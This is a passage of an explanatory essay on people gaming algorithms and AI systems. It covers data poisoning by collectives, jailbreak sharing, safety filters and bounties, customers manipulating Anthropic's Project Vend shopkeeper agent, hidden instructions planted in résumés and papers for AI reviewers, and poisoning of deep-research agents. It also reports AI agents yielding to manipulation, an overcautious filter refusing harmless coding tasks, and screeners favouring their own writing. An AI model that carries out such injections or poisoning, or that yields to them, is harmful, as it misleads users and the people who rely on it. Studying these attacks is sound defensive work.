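If each trick added 5 points an hour, a member could spend half an hour on each and gain 2.5 points on both scores. This would raise every score the scheme can measure by more than exercise does, so no rule that rewards higher scores could make exercise the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can encourage a particular kind of effort, a simple weighted sum of the features can too. If no weights work, a more complex formula won't help, and the platform needs to measure different things. Uber's flat surge payments apply a similar idea to trips.

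### How many people it takes to move a model

One person's data hardly affect a model trained on millions of records, but a group's data can. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculate how large the group has to be. Its members add a signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a CV, and attach a label they want, such as "software developer". They succeed if the trained model gives that label to anyone whose CV contains the signal. The main result is

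S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

- S(α) is the success rate, the share of people who would get the desired label if they added the signal.
- α is the group's share of the people in the training data.
- ξ is the largest share of everyone's unedited data that already contains the signal.
- Δ is the largest margin, from 0 to 1, by which the unedited data favour another label when the signal is present.
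- ε measures how far the model is from the best possible one for its training data, with 0 meaning that it is optimal. (In performative prediction the same letter means something else.)

The rarity of the signal matters most, because the group competes only with other data that contain it. With an optimal model (ε = 0) and the least favourable margin (Δ = 1), the formula guarantees 90% success at these sizes:

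| Unedited data that already contain the signal | Group needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% |

They tested this on 29,783 CVs from a freelancing platform, 25,000 of them for training. They trained a small language model to predict each freelancer's skills, repeating the training more than 2,000 times with different edits to the CVs. Members consistently controlled the prediction when they inserted a rare character every 20 words and also changed their label, even when they made up well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs.

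Freelancers can usually edit their own text but not the label a platform attaches to it, so in a second version only people who already had the desired label inserted the character. About 10% of them had to do this, or 1% to 5% of all the CVs depending on how common the label was, before the model included the desired skill among its predictions. Even then, the model did not reliably rank that skill first.

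Better training made the model easier to influence, because a model that learns its data more thoroughly also learns the group's signal better. But the platform in the experiment did not defend itself. A real platform could delete rare characters before training, and the group would then have to find a less noticeable signal.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues also consider why anyone would join. If membership costs c, and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when

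S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

With c at 0.3 and γ at 0.5, the group must already succeed 60% of the time before a newcomer gains by joining. The CV exploit may be even harder to organise, because once the model has learned the signal, anyone who hears about it can add the character to their own CV. That puts γ close to 1, so almost everyone would rather wait. #DeclineNow faced a similar problem with drivers who accepted every order.

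### Careless members and rival groups

The formula assumes that every member follows the instructions. Karan and colleagues add a term for members who do not. This term grows with the ratio of careless members to careful ones, and with how often the careless members' data link the signal to a different label. In their tests, errors in the label did much more damage than errors in the text alone, and putting the right character in the wrong place did less damage than using the wrong character. An organiser with limited time should therefore check the labels first and the placement of characters last.

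Separate groups can also undermine each other without knowing it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to about 25% when another group was active. Some conflict is unsurprising when both groups use the same character to promote different jobs, but it also occurred with different characters, because the software that prepared the text for the model treated two unfamiliar characters as identical. The members would have had no way of knowing this. With characters that the software could tell apart, a second group sometimes helped the first.

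*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Suppose four groups each make up 0.5% of users. If they link the same signal to the same label, they are as strong as a single group of 2%. If their signals are unrelated, each group is only as strong as it would be alone. If they link the same signal to different labels, they cancel each other out, and the theory generally doesn't guarantee success for any of them.

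To check these guarantees, Battiloro and colleagues trained two common types of classifier on artificial data and on US census records. The guarantees held in 118 of 120 tests, but they can be very conservative. In one simulation, a group needed more than 30,000 of the two million records before the theory guaranteed even 10% success. The CV experiment suggests that real groups may need far fewer people than such guarantees require.

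### Do ordinary users respond at all?

All of this theory assumes that people notice the rule and adapt to it. Sellers and drivers do, but they have money at stake. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do so when they have little to gain beyond better music.

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told a random half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and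 the rest nothing new. The player chose every song at random, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed.

Participants who thought likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Some may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That explains less well why people who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned. Participants over 35 responded, as did younger ones.

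About 47% of people asked about their ordinary use of apps described deliberately shaping what an algorithm would show them. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied a good deal between attempts. Some people hid songs they enjoyed to avoid hearing too many like them. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear similar bands.

Such users may help the algorithm serve them, but they make its data harder to interpret. If a new algorithm gets more likes, people may prefer its choices, or they may be working harder to correct them. In their earlier theoretical model, Cen and colleagues show that data collected from strategic users under one algorithm can mislead a platform about how those users would behave under another.

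The experiment supports the assumption that ordinary people respond to an algorithm, but not that they find their best response. The participants knew what the algorithm was supposed to track, which app users normally have to guess. Even so, those who were told that listening time mattered did not clearly change their listening times. Participants whose recommendations were at stake also followed the information no more closely than those whose recommendations were not.

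A lender that sets its cut-off on the assumption that everyone who would gain from gaming will do it can reject qualified applicants when only some do. Suppose only half of the 1,000 applicants who would gain from gaming do it. With a cut-off of 600, the lender wrongly approves 100 people. With a cut-off of 640, it instead rejects 100 qualified applicants.

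## People dealing with AI systems since 2022: chat users, customers and job applicants

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take ordinary writing as their input. Anyone can reword a message to a chatbot in seconds and see at once whether the new version works, so even a small gain can justify the effort. By contrast, a borrower who wants to game a credit score needs savings or a stranger's account.

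People have been trying to game AI systems since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chat users want answers the model refuses to give, customers want discounts from AI sales agents, and job applicants and academic authors want good marks from AI systems that read their work.

### Prompts shared in 2023

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. The model cannot check who is asking or what they will do with the answer, so it has to rely on what they write. A jailbreak is a message that gets around these refusals. It counts as gaming if only the wording of the request changes and the answer is as dangerous as before. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose, gets a refusal and then explains that the question is about patient safety has given the model better information, but someone with worse intentions can give the same explanation.

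In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

Only 803 accounts had posted these jailbreaks, and 632 posted just one. Commenters often debated whether the prompts worked at all. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, posting nine each on average. The most active posted 36 in 250 days and adapted them to newer models. The figures do not show how many people copied the prompts. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months, but many may only have read it.

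Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar text. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts posted the prompts in each of these small families, in two places over 42 days. For the larger families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that prompts which work spread widely while the others soon disappear. But a family with more prompts will usually cover more places and a longer period even if all prompts work equally well. The 208 days run from a family's first variant to its last, so they do not show that any single prompt worked for that long.

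Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because its users had asked one another to keep the prompts off public sites, where the developer might notice them. A user can share a jailbreak with a friend without losing anything, but it may stop working if too many people copy it. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection came from public websites, so this caution seems to have mattered less.

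OpenAI did patch many of these prompts. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, and 39 worked less than a tenth of the time. New variants could still succeed, and one of the study's most effective prompts had by then been online for more than 240 days.

### Filters and rewards for finding jailbreaks

Developers have since added filters, separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its first filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in tests from 86% to 4.4%. The company then challenged outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different questions, and they found one. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse slightly more often.

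In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly available universal jailbreak for its chemical and biological filters since it improved them in May 2025. This is a large change from 2023, when anyone could copy a working prompt from Reddit, but it applies only to a narrow set of topics. Anthropic said in the same report that effective universal jailbreaks are widely known for most AI models without such filters. The firms it pays to look for jailbreaks in private forums and black markets had found no universal ones, but the company acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right places.

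Anthropic now offers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have taken part. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2023, people who found a jailbreak could gain little from it beyond the answers and some attention, so they had little reason not to share it. A large reward gives them a reason to keep it secret, though they might sell it to someone else for more. The company has said that it looks for universal jailbreaks on sale. It had fixed all but the latest of the ones it learned about privately, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

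Some users can also get the answers without gaming the filter. Anthropic exempts people who need the answers for work, after checking their organisation by hand. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. This helps in cases like the nurse's, where the model cannot verify a good reason, but only if Anthropic is willing to vet the employer.

None of these figures measure how many users attempt a jailbreak. Anthropic considered analysing past conversations to measure how often people find one, but gave this a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. The success rates in its tests measure how well the filters withstand people trying to break them, and ordinary users might be much less determined or skilled.

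### The two-week withdrawal of Fable 5

The most serious jailbreak of 2026 came from company researchers rather than users trading prompts. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies got past its restrictions within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether.

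Fable 5 returned after about two weeks with a new filter. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic calls this a wider "safety margin", meaning a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a wider margin blocks for each extra harmful one it stops. Suppose users send a million programming requests and 100 of them are harmful. A narrow filter blocks 90 of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest, which is about 1,000 harmless requests. A wider filter blocks 97 of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest, or about 10,000. The change stops seven more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones. A developer may accept this if a single harmful request that gets through could do great damage. But more honest users are then refused, as more qualified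 borrowers are when a lender raises its cut-off.

Anthropic has also drafted a 0-to-4 scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It considers how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest mark for being easy to find. How much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools depends on the date. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, the rating would have been high. Today it would be zero, because every security scanner can detect that flaw.

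A developer can also ban users. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the number of appeals. The figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how many people were banned for jailbreaking or how many of those bans were mistakes. The low rate is as hard to interpret as the small number of ride-hailing drivers reinstated in Chicago.

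### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

The best-documented case of customers gaming an AI agent is Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic began in its San Francisco office in early 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the office messaging system to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees.

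A discount makes sense for a shop when it wins a sale the shop would otherwise lose. Claudius, an AI running a shop, could judge how much customers were willing to pay only from their messages. Employees soon learned that they could get discounts just by asking. They talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

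One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, the discount turns a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss on almost every sale. Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A human shopkeeper who lost money this way would probably have become harder to persuade.

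The shop lost money through bad management as well as customers' persuasion. Its value fell most sharply when it bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, because it had quoted prices without checking the cost. It also did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Anthropic did not separate the losses caused by persuasion from those caused by bad management.

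Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer versions of Claude and added shops in New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item and could collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considered these procedures among the most effective changes. Prices rose, customers waited longer, and loss-making weeks became rare.

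Another change was a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many.

A refund can cost far more than a discount. On a $10 item, a 20% discount gives up $2 and a refund gives up all $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five refused discounts. Anthropic gives percentages without the underlying numbers, so the overall effect is unclear, but it thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash, the chief executive agent. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses. The 80% fall in discounts is hard to credit to Cash alone, because Anthropic had improved the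 instructions and employees had begun to tire of asking.

They moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular option. Claudius accepted this without evidence and ended up announcing that a human employee had won the job, and the organisers had to step in. Unlike asking for a discount, which is ordinary bargaining, making a false claim about other people's votes is deceit as well as gaming.

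Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, and suspects that this caused the problem by making the shopkeeper behave more like an obliging friend than a business. It had not trained the model for shopkeeping or added special defences against manipulation, so a company that did both might lose less. However, these customers worked at an AI company and mostly wanted to amuse themselves. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system in their newsroom.

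### Customer service and refunds

Evidence from ordinary businesses is mostly anecdotal. In December 2023, for example, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its AI assistant to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and posted the conversation online. The assistant could not complete a sale and the dealer did not hand over the car, so the visitor gained only publicity.

Customers have a much stronger reason to game an AI agent that can pay out money. Suppose a shop's agent can refund up to $20 without proof, a false complaint takes five minutes, and half of these complaints succeed. A customer can then earn an average of $10 per complaint. If the shop requires a photograph or a human decision after the first refund on each account, the customer can collect only once this way, but an honest customer who receives two damaged parcels will have to wait for the second refund.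 False refund claims are much older than AI, so a rise in them after a company adopts an AI agent would not by itself show that customers were exploiting the agent.

### Hidden instructions in papers and résumés

Some applicants now hide text in their résumés, as website owners once did on their pages. They add either keywords or instructions to an AI system, and some web pages carry similar instructions for AI assistants. This is a clear case of gaming, because the hidden text does not make the applicant any better qualified. It is also easy to expose, because converting the résumé to plain text shows the hidden words to a recruiter, who can then reject the applicant for dishonesty. Figures for how common this is come mainly from recruitment companies, which count what their own tools detect among their own clients' applicants, so they do not give a rate for job seekers in general.

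In peer review for journals and conferences, other researchers judge a paper before publication, and some reviewers hand part of that work to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers in July 2025. The papers were on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before review. Some of the instructions asked only for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the assessment.

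Eighteen is a minimum, because the search used phrases typical of such instructions and would have missed unusual ones. Authors can also include the text in the version they send to reviewers and delete it before publication. A search that month of published, peer-reviewed papers found no examples.

These authors may not have gained anything. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found in real papers. The instruction told the AI reviewer not to list weaknesses, but the reviewer listed them anyway, and it gave the paper a high rating with or without the hidden text. Other instructions do work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the research, cites controlled studies in which hidden text raised ratings and reduced the number of reported weaknesses in several AI review systems. The researchers who hid text in the 18 papers may have copied the trick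 without testing it, much as fan clubs kept following advice they had seen fail.

Elsevier prohibits reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it. Where a ban applies, hidden text in a paper can influence only a reviewer who is breaking the rules, and some authors have defended it as a trap for them. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author. The defence would be more convincing if the hidden text were an instruction to include a harmless, unusual phrase, which would reveal the use of AI without changing the verdict. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, declared in July 2025 that hiding text to obtain a favourable AI review is misconduct.

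A ban on hidden text doesn't stop authors from rewriting their papers to suit AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In related work, researchers kept the evidence the same and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Authors can do this themselves with the same kind of model that a reviewer might use. Some of these revisions may make the paper clearer for human readers too, and a conference could hardly punish authors for rewriting.

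The research also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, so wording that gets a favorable review from one AI is more likely to get one from the others.

### AI screeners that prefer AI writing

Employers use language models to sort résumés, and many applicants use language models to write them. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models produce their own versions of each. The same models then acted as screeners and compared the versions.

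Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were much less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own résumés over those from two competing models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had no consistent preference. An applicant might therefore benefit from using AI even without knowing which model the employer uses.

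To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If 10 in 100 applicants with human-written résumés were shortlisted, about 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the screener's model would be. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

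These are simulations with models from 2024 and early 2025, and they don't use employers' records. Employers may also combine an AI score with other information, such as a test or a referral, which would reduce the advantage. But applicants can benefit without hidden text or false statements, and may not know that the advantage exists. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a résumé is in effect gaming the screener, even if they don't intend to.

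Employers can reduce the bias fairly easily. Xu and colleagues instructed the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its content. They also had the model vote with smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. Depending on the model, these measures cut the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%. A 63% cut to an 80% bias would still leave a noticeable advantage.

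### What a cover letter used to show

AI writing can mislead human employers too. Suppose a tailored cover letter is worth 10 minutes of an applicant's time. A strong programmer quickly understands what the job requires and can write one in 5 minutes, but a weak programmer would need 20 and so sends a standard letter. Employers can then judge ability by whether the letter is tailored, even if the job involves no writing. Once a chatbot can write a tailored letter for either applicant in one minute, both will send one, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of costly signal in 1973.

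Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, a large website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. They studied the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal. The website's algorithm ranked applicants mostly by reputation and did not use the proposals, so applicants wrote them for the employer.

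The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, based on nine questions such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details and understood the goal. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for being tailored. They measured effort by the time between opening a job post and applying.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
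|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time from opening the post to applying | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average winning price | $113 | $108 |
| Jobs won by the lowest price | 24% | 16% |

(The later figure for time covers only jobs posted from late March 2024.)

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had reason to value tailoring, because tailored proposals tended to come from applicants who had put in more effort, and those applicants were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and a good proposal no longer predicted whether the applicant would finish the work.

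In April 2023, Freelancer.com began offering paying members a tool that wrote proposals for them. Among proposals written with it, those that took less effort tended to score higher. Applicants used the tool for 14% of applications in the later period, but total use of AI was probably higher, since the website could not detect proposals that people wrote with ChatGPT and pasted in.

AI also made programmers more productive, and employers may have begun to post different kinds of jobs. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%.

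The simulation removes the signal completely, so it may overstate what AI has done so far. The actual fall in winning prices, from $113 to $108, is close to the simulated one, but it could have other causes, such as the doubling of applications per job. The lowest bidder also won less often than before, but with twice as many competitors for each job, that could happen even if employers cared more about price.

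Using AI to write an application is not always gaming. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and others in which software that helped people write their résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring. With AI, a good programmer with poor English may be able to show an employer that they understand the job. But a weak programmer can get the same letter from the same tool, and other information on the website was a poor substitute for letters that employers could use to judge ability. In Galdin and Silbert's model, observable characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

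In the simulation, employers lost almost nothing, because the less capable workers they hired also charged less. Workers as a group lost about 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time on writing.

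## AI answers since 2023: websites and sellers competing to be recommended

A company that gets an AI assistant to recommend its product may reach everyone who asks a similar question, whereas an applicant who games an AI screener is competing for one job. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults in which more than half said they used AI to search the web. Website owners have responded with generative engine optimization, the practice of shaping web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Some marketers call it answer engine optimization.

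### From question to answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI assistant typically answers a question using web search. If someone asks for the best kettle for a small office, a language model turns the question into several simpler searches, such as "quiet kettle review". A search engine returns pages for each search. The model then selects pages, summarises them in a single answer and attaches citations to some of its sentences.

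The assistant cannot test kettles, so it uses their descriptions on web pages as a proxy for quality. Outsiders have little influence over which searches the assistant runs, but they can affect which pages the search engine returns through search engine optimization. They can also affect what the model selects and how it summarizes it, because the wording of a page may change the recommendation. PageRank made a page's position depend on other people's links, whereas a language model again reads words that the page's own author controls. A citation can make a claim look verified even if it links to the seller's own website.

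To influence an answer, a page has to get through all these steps. If a search returns the page in 10% of runs, and the model recommends the product in 30% of those, the product appears in 3% of answers. Rewriting the page so that the model recommends the product twice as often raises this to only 6%. Many experiments give the page directly to the model, so they measure how often the model recommends the product but not how often a search returns the page.

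### The first measurements

An AI answer has no ranked list, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer cited each page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. In an answer with five sentences that each cite a different page, a sentence of w words in position p counts as

w × e^(−p/5)

If the sentences are equally long, the first page gets about 29% of the total and the last about 13%.

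For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the top five pages from Google and asked it to write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the pages and generated the answer again.

| Change to the page | Weighted share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
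| Make the writing more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
| Add citations | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

Keyword stuffing, which had worked on the first search engines, made a page less visible. Results were similar on Perplexity, a commercial assistant, where adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1% and adding extra keywords lowered it to 21.9%.

Some of these changes can improve a page, since a relevant quotation or a reliable source makes it more useful, but others are gaming. One rewritten article about robots and jobs gained a claim of a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, although the method was supposed to change the presentation and add little new information.

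The gains also depended on what other sites did. When all five pages added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115% more visible on average, while the top page became 30% less visible. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as an opportunity for small websites, but the five pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, so they cannot all gain. Owners may end up rewriting their pages just to keep the same share, as many already do for search engines.

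### Tests on current assistants

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rewritten pages on current AI assistants. They invented 80 brands and, for each, published six versions of a product with identical specifications. One version had a plain description and reviews, and the other five had text rewritten by different methods. They gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini links to the six pages and asked for a ranking. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

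A method called CORE, from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), did far better than that. It repeatedly revises a product's text in response to a language model's rankings. The table shows how often CORE's version came first when all six had the same price.

| Assistant | Links in random order | CORE's link last | CORE's link first |
|---|---|---|---|
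| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Grok | 65.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 82.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |

On ChatGPT, moving the link from last to first place added 20 percentage points without any change to the page. On Grok and Gemini, CORE did worse in both fixed orders than in random order, so its own position cannot be the only cause. The order of the other links may have mattered, or the assistants may have changed between tests.

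Three of the researchers had also helped develop CORE, and its final revisions used ChatGPT's rankings as feedback. This gave CORE an advantage on ChatGPT, though it also led on the two other assistants when the order was random. But text tuned for one model can do badly with another. CORE failed with Anthropic's Claude, which received the text directly and had no web access. When the versions differed slightly in price, Claude put CORE's version first for only 3% of brands and the plain version first for 45%.

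Kong and colleagues also found that all 80 product descriptions from the method that adds statistics contained figures that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The method's instructions allow hypothetical data. Invented figures were not enough to win, since these versions came first for only 10% of brands on ChatGPT when prices differed slightly.

Xiyang Hu, who studies AI rankings at Arizona State University, has worked on manipulation that is harder to notice. Hu co-wrote StealthRank, which *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes as optimizing text for both rank and fluency so that it evades filters that look for improbable strings of words. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which Hu also co-wrote, presents a method that chooses the words in two stages. Hu's more recent work also covers the retrieval step, with text meant to work whatever question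 the user asks.

*GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 manipulation methods and found that a language model could tell ordinary text from text manipulated by any method that had a meaningful effect, but that filtering out the manipulated text was still hard. False alarms are one difficulty, as they are for jailbreak filters. If manipulated pages are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can remove more honest pages than manipulated ones.

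### A hot dog contest that never happened

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

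Germain's deliberate manipulation worked with a single page on a site that few people visited. But Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for the topic he chose, so one page can easily dominate the results. His test does not show that one page can displace a claim that thousands of other pages support.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain with an article that ranked her first, but the assistant she tested still named him. Germain suspects his claim had an advantage because other sites had repeated it by then, including the BBC, which had said it was false. If he is right, an article that exposes a false claim can also make it more visible to an assistant.

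Ahrefs ran a more demanding test in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, where a fake investigation on the publishing site Medium contradicted the official answers on an invented brand's own website. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, all repeated the false details. Ahrefs sells tools for monitoring visibility, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The brand also had no history, so the result is weak evidence about companies that many independent sites have covered.

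Other experiments have promoted products or companies that do not exist. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend a fake deodorant over real ones. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the marketing agency Fractl found that AI models recommended a fictional company in "up to 100%" of test runs, which is the highest result rather than the average.

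### Sellers on Reddit

Reddit became valuable to assistants partly because search engine optimization had made other websites less trustworthy. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) explains that Google had begun to favour Reddit because its conversations seemed more genuine. One industry analysis found that ChatGPT cites Reddit more than any other site except Wikipedia. A recommendation on Reddit thus came to stand in for an honest customer's opinion, and sellers could fake one by posting as customers.

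In late May 2026, the volunteer moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which people use for bodybuilding). Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators blamed companies using the forum to influence AI answers. The moderators also mentioned a wider surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use, so not every unwanted post came from a seller.

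The moderators' account is evidence that companies tried to manipulate AI answers, but not that they succeeded. Nobody has published a comparison of AI answers about peptides with and without the companies' posts. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) show in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that such posts could influence deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open systems retrieved led to pages written by users, such as Reddit threads. The same pages often came up for different questions. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about a group of products.

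The researchers added a short promotional text to one of the search results before it reached the agent, without posting anything on Reddit. When the agent received the altered result, 38% to 51% of its reports mentioned what the text promoted. The rate across all reports is lower because the search does not always return the page. For example, if the search returns the page in 60% of runs and the agent mentions the product in 45% of those, 27% of all reports will mention it.

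In another test with 460 questions about supplements, changing one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues could not run these tests on the commercial systems without putting false content on the real web. But Google's Gemini Deep Research could also be vulnerable, because 12.1% of its citations led to pages written by users.

### Fake shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested how often assistants send shoppers to dangerous websites. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives examples of the questions, such as whether a brand ships internationally. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of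 Gemini's.

The broad definition of a risky site included shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could later take over (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Podqi found that about 9% of the 6,795 answers mentioned a risky site, counting those that warned the shopper. Of these, 57% recommended the site (about 5% of all answers), 34% gave the link without a warning and 9% advised against it.

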